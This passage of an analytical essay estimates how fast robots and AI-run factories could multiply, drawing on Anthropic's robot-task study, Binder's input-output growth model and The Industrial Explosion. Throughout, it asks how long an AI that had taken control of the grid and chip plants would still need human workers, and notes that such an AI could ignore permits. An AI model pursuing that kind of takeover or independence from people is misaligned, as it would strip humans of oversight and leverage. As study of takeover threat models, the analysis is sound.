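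For construction, the argument rests on plausibility. Nobody sells a robot that can catch a hanging steel beam and bolt it into place. He thinks this is because such a machine would go unused without a capable enough controller. He admits he has not graded the construction tasks one by one, which would be the rigorous way to settle the question.

Three kinds of task worry him most:

- *Floppy materials.* Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness, the bundle of cables inside a car or an appliance.
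- *Force applied in place.* A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free. A robot might have to clamp itself to the structure first.
- *Work by feel.* Some fasteners sit inside cabinets and some connectors behind flanges, where no camera can see them, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch.

The last of these looks the hardest, whether or not Brooks is right about touch more broadly. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* notes that some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that nobody has made them tough enough for heavy use. Designers could avoid much of the problem by building equipment for machines to maintain, with modules that slide onto pins and connect automatically. That would help with new factories, but an AI that took over today's grid and chip plants would still have to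 work with their existing cabinets.

Binder guesses that today's machines could not do a few per cent of the tasks, even with AGI controlling them. He considers this a minor obstacle to growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour.

The same remaining work is a serious obstacle to AIs surviving without people. This estimate assumes that 30 million people sustain today's AI systems, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. If machines did 97 per cent of their work, the AIs would still need about 900,000 people. Machines would have to do 99.97 per cent to reduce that number to 8,000. An economy could therefore grow explosively while its AIs still could not survive without human workers.

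### What robots can do, and what pays

Unlike the inventory above, which covers what AGI could do with suitable machines, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers what robots can do now. It finds that they can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, or 34 per cent of all working hours, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks.

The study covers some 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* reports that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help judge what robots can do. Robots that need a rebuilt workplace score lower than those that can start work in an existing one. The scale has four levels, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026):

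| Level | Where a robot can do the task | Share of physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | nowhere yet | 26.3% |
| E1 | only in a place built for the machine, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| E2 and E3 | in a tidy workplace such as a warehouse (E2), or in unpredictable places such as streets (E3) | 23.9% together |

Two-thirds of the tasks that robots "can do" therefore require a purpose-built setting. Building that setting costs money, and the robot must also replace enough of a worker's job to be worth it. Robots can do 97 per cent of a packer's work, and the robot system costs $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for the person. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains that a robot can make a weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks quality. Machines for all of that would cost about five times as much as the welder. Robots also cost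 several times as much as people for cleaning and dishwashing.

A task counts towards the three-quarters if some robot can do it somewhere suitable, but towards the 0.3 per cent only if an employer would save money by buying the robot. The second figure is a good guide to how quickly companies will replace people while people are available to hire. It is a poor guide to what an AI would do after losing its human workers, because the AI would have no wages to compare with the price of a robot. It would have to use whatever steel, chips and electricity the machines required, or leave the work undone.

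The important figure for that AI is the 26.3 per cent. Anthropic names nursing and general repair as jobs that robots can do little of, even in highly controlled places. A society of machines needs repairs, though not nurses. Repair is therefore a weak spot for robots in both inventories, which use quite different methods.

The three-quarters figure may also be too high. Rivière and Denain assessed robots for the research group Epoch AI on reliability, speed, cost and the ability to adapt to new places and objects. They found that robots are in commercial use for navigation but not for most industrial and household tasks. This fits the top of Anthropic's list, where nearly all of the ten most exposed jobs involve driving or operating vehicles, but it gives less support to the claims about handling objects.

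How soon the share rises from 0.3 per cent depends on the price of robots. Anthropic forecasts that the share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent if prices keep falling by 3 per cent a year, a total fall of about 70 per cent (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). The first 20 per cent fall in price would raise the share only to 0.8 per cent.

But IDC's average price for a humanoid fell by about 19 per cent in one year. At that pace, a 70 per cent fall would take about six years. This comparison is too favourable to robots, because the body is only part of the cost of a working system and the average also falls when buyers choose smaller models. Still, the 40-year forecast depends heavily on the assumption that robot prices will follow their past trend.

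Anthropic also found that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work that was still beyond them. If that continued, half of the 26.3 per cent would still be out of reach after about 34 years. Lee's median of fifty years for a self-sufficient AI looks reasonable on that trend, but Cotra's forecast requires the trend to break.

### From 60,000 humanoids to 10 million

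A simple sum shows how much depends on the growth rate. Smart Analytics Global expects makers to ship about 60,000 humanoids this year. If output multiplies by the same factor m every year, then:

years needed = log(target ÷ 60,000) ÷ log(m)

A target of 10 million robots a year is about 167 times present output. Reaching it would take 7.4 years if output doubled every year (log(167) ÷ log(2)) and 4.7 years if it tripled.

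| Output multiplies each year by | 1 million a year | 10 million a year | 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.9 years | 12.6 years | 18.3 years |
| 2 | 4.1 years | 7.4 years | 10.7 years |
| 3 | 2.6 years | 4.7 years | 6.8 years |

A small change in the growth rate moves these dates by years, but the starting number matters much less. If only 31 per cent of this year's humanoids go to factories, shops and similar places, as in IDC's data for the first half of the year, useful output is about 19,000. Starting from that number adds 1.7 years if output doubles every year. Disagreements between the firms that count robots therefore make little difference.

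Shipments are now growing faster than the rate in any row of the table, but from a tiny base. Industrial arms do far more work and are a better guide to steady growth. Factories installed about 11 per cent more of them in 2025 than in 2024. At that rate, annual installations would double in nearly seven years.

Car makers could provide the factories. Humanoids use the same kinds of parts as cars, including motors, batteries and sensors, and building several million humanoids a year would take only a fraction of current car-making capacity. Tesla has talked of converting a car line to make a million Optimus robots a year. Figure and another maker, 1X, have opened factories that can each build about ten thousand a year, and both plan to reach a hundred thousand. These plans deserve scepticism, since Tesla did not produce the ten thousand robots it promised for 2025, but they suggest that factory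 space will not be the main limit on production if buyers want the robots.

### People first, then robots

The sum above takes the growth rate as given. *The Industrial Explosion* tries to derive one, in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold. This figure is the product of three guesses. Better instructions would make workers about twice as productive, better planning would make firms about three times as productive, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers:

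2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10.

The first two factors are based on evidence that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The estimate also assumes, with less support, that an AI could bring everyone up to that standard. Some firms do better because they have newer machines or attract better workers, and instructions through an earpiece would not supply either. If each factor were 1.5, output would rise only about 3.4 times. So far, Luna and Mona, the AI managers in Andon Labs' shop and café, have given no reason to expect the larger figure.

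In the second stage, robots build robots. Two calculations both lead to a robot doubling time of about a year.

1. American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. Capital that reproduced itself at that rate would double in about two years. Clever AI management might speed this up by a factor of two to four.
2. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as the average person, would do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. The builders would then need new factories, and hurried construction costs more, which stretches the estimate to one or two years. Savings on human planners and engineers bring it back to about one.

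The second calculation is weaker because a robot that has earned its price in wages has not made another robot. Someone still has to use the money to make motors, and a shortage of motors would raise their price. *The Industrial Explosion* therefore gives the second method less weight, and its introduction calls the whole analysis a rough research note. Neither method accounts for how long the robots last. A fleet that could copy itself once a year would shrink if its robots wore out in six months.

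The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Estimates of its doubling time come from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so doubling times of days or weeks might be physically possible. Like Cotra's comparison with bacteria, these examples do not show when anyone could build such machines.

### An economy in a table

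Binder's model starts from the 2017 US input-output tables, the latest edition, rather than from a guess about how much a single robot can earn. The tables record purchases between 402 industries. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs a certain amount of electricity, ore and machining for every tonne it produces. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

Binder's method first replaces human labour with robots and chips, which the economy produces like any other goods. It then uses a result of the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Every industry has to grow at that rate, because twice as many robot factories need twice as many motors.

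In the model, the automated economy doubles about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy cannot grow like this because nobody can manufacture workers. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace things that have worn out. Robots and chips are a small part of the automated economy's output, so even a tenfold rise in their cost barely slows its growth.

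Yearly doubling would not begin at once. Binder ran a simpler version of the model with 71 sectors to see how the present economy could reach that rate, and overall production took several years to double. Electricity generation took about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production rose from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, faster than if it had doubled every year from 60,000.

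The model's weakest assumption is its starting point. It begins when AI can already do everything a remote worker can, and Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots. He says current systems are not close to this. The tables cannot be used to test whether an AI that can do office work could also do physical work, because they contain no information about what a robot arm can learn.

The difference from Anthropic's study is largest on price. Binder imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, and so pays for itself in six weeks:

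$30,000 ÷ ($30 × 168 hours a week) = 6 weeks

Even if it worked only one 40-hour shift a week, it would take 25 weeks. The system that Anthropic prices for packers costs only slightly less than a packer earns in a year. Part of the gap arises because one figure describes systems that companies can buy now and the other describes a robot with human abilities. Using the growth model requires assuming that this gap closes before the modeled growth begins.

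### Demand, delay and know-how

Critics doubt that robots will multiply so fast, partly because too few people want to buy them. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 0.3 per cent of the country's work is about half a million jobs. If makers doubled their output each year from 60,000 and sold every robot in the United States, they would fill those jobs by the fourth year. Other countries would add customers, but lower wages make robots harder to justify there. Output can therefore keep doubling each year only if robots become much cheaper or much more capable within a few years.

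Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery once that happens, because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers. The argument is convincing for a world with AGI but has little bearing on the years before it. An AI in control could also order robots that no customer wanted.

Building time is a more serious limit. Let g be the rate at which machines could reproduce themselves if new ones started work immediately, and L the delay before they do. The actual growth rate r then satisfies:

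r = g × e^(−r × L)

Yearly doubling corresponds to g = 0.69. If every new machine had to wait 25.6 months, the average completion time for large American manufacturing projects, r would be 0.34 and doubling would take just over two years. In this worst case, delays roughly halve the speed of growth. With a six-month delay, doubling would take 1.3 years. Most equipment can be delivered faster than a factory can be built, so the model's figure of well under two years is credible.

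Permits can add to those delays or stop a project altogether. Binder thinks they would only move projects elsewhere, because a neighbouring state would welcome the robots if one American state banned them, and China might not hold back if the United States did. The argument is plausible for factories but weaker for mines, which have to be where the copper is, and power lines, which have to reach customers. Permits would restrain companies and governments, but an AI that had already taken control could ignore them.

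The tables show what a chip plant buys, but not the unwritten know-how that worries Lee. Binder replies that office work also depends on unwritten knowledge, so an AI able to do every remote job must already be good at acquiring it. Copies of the AI might then share what each one learned. He also doubts that the world's text and video leave out as much of this knowledge as the objection assumes.

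That answer is stronger if people are still there, because in the growth model AIs would learn the trades over years of building, alongside the workers who know them.

Another criticism is that the models present a possible growth rate as a forecast. Von Neumann's method gives the maximum rate, which an economy reaches only if it reinvests everything. An economy that reinvested half would double about every 20 months by Binder's figures. He expects competition to push countries towards the maximum. He also says that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so the model estimates how fast growth would be but not when it would start.

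Second Thoughts makes a similar complaint about the evidence from robots themselves. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid the hard parts. The post described physical AI as mostly confined, at the time, to test facilities and demonstration videos. Some robots have since done paid work, but independent tests of open policies, such as RoboDojo, mostly support the complaint.

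### Whether the models are too slow

The models may also underestimate the speed of robot growth. Binder assumes no new technology and keeps production methods as they were in 2017, when companies designed them around human workers. He calls the result conservative and expects AI to transform the methods within a few doublings.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly the growth of robot production could speed up. In many industries, costs fall predictably as total production grows. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories would make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Estimates for other products suggest that the cost would halve after one to five doublings of the number of robots. Computer chips improved much faster than that, and some energy technologies more slowly.

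If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in 5.25 years, compared with nine years if it doubled once a year. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the same growth would take seven years.

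Building time weakens this argument too. With a delay of 25.6 months, doubling g cuts the actual doubling time only from about two years to 1.4 years. Faster growth would therefore require faster construction as well as cheaper robots. It would also require the cost declines measured over decades, when people did the research, to continue at a speed no industry has experienced.

I would put more weight on the early years of these models than on the later ones.

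### Open policies before and after capable software

All of these growth models assume control software that does not yet exist. The doubling times in *The Industrial Explosion* start when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and Binder's start with AGI. The open policies in the laboratory trials fell far short of either. Anthropic's index instead describes present robots, and it shows how little they can replace at present prices.

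Before that software exists, an open policy could make robots cost-effective for more work. If a company spends three times the price of an arm on installing and programming it, and a free policy halves that expense, the total cost falls by 37.5 per cent, from 4 times the arm's price to 2.5 times. Anthropic's figures imply that robots would be competitive for 0.8 per cent of work if costs fell by 20 per cent and for 10 per cent if costs fell by 70 per cent, so a free policy that saved this much would put the share somewhere between the two. That would mean many more robots than today, but far fewer than a machine economy would need, and companies would still have to record examples for each new task.

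Open robot policies could also give engineers a reason to build machines that nobody makes now. If construction robots are missing because no controller is good enough to run them, a free and adequate controller would help a small manufacturer more than a large one, which could train its own. More kinds of robot would then be available when better software arrived.

Once that software exists, openness would have little effect on how fast robots multiply. In the models, factories, power stations and construction time limit growth, and copying the software costs almost nothing whether or not outsiders can download it. Openness would mainly affect who can take part. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. If open release cut that lead to six months, the country would produce about 1.4 times as much.

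Wider access would also make a slowdown harder to enforce. Binder points out that even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep the necessary robots and AI systems out of every other country. They could not take back weights that people had already copied, so they would have to control the robots instead. That would be easier in one respect, because a robot factory is hard to hide.

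Binder's broader worry is that people could lose their leverage over those who govern them. Rulers have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks full automation could let them ignore the public, as some oil-rich governments can. An AI that had taken control would be in the same position. But in his model, that independence comes only after a build-out of several years, when robots are scarce and factories may hire more people than before. Even if an AI downloaded the robot software at the start, it would still need those workers until the build-out ended.
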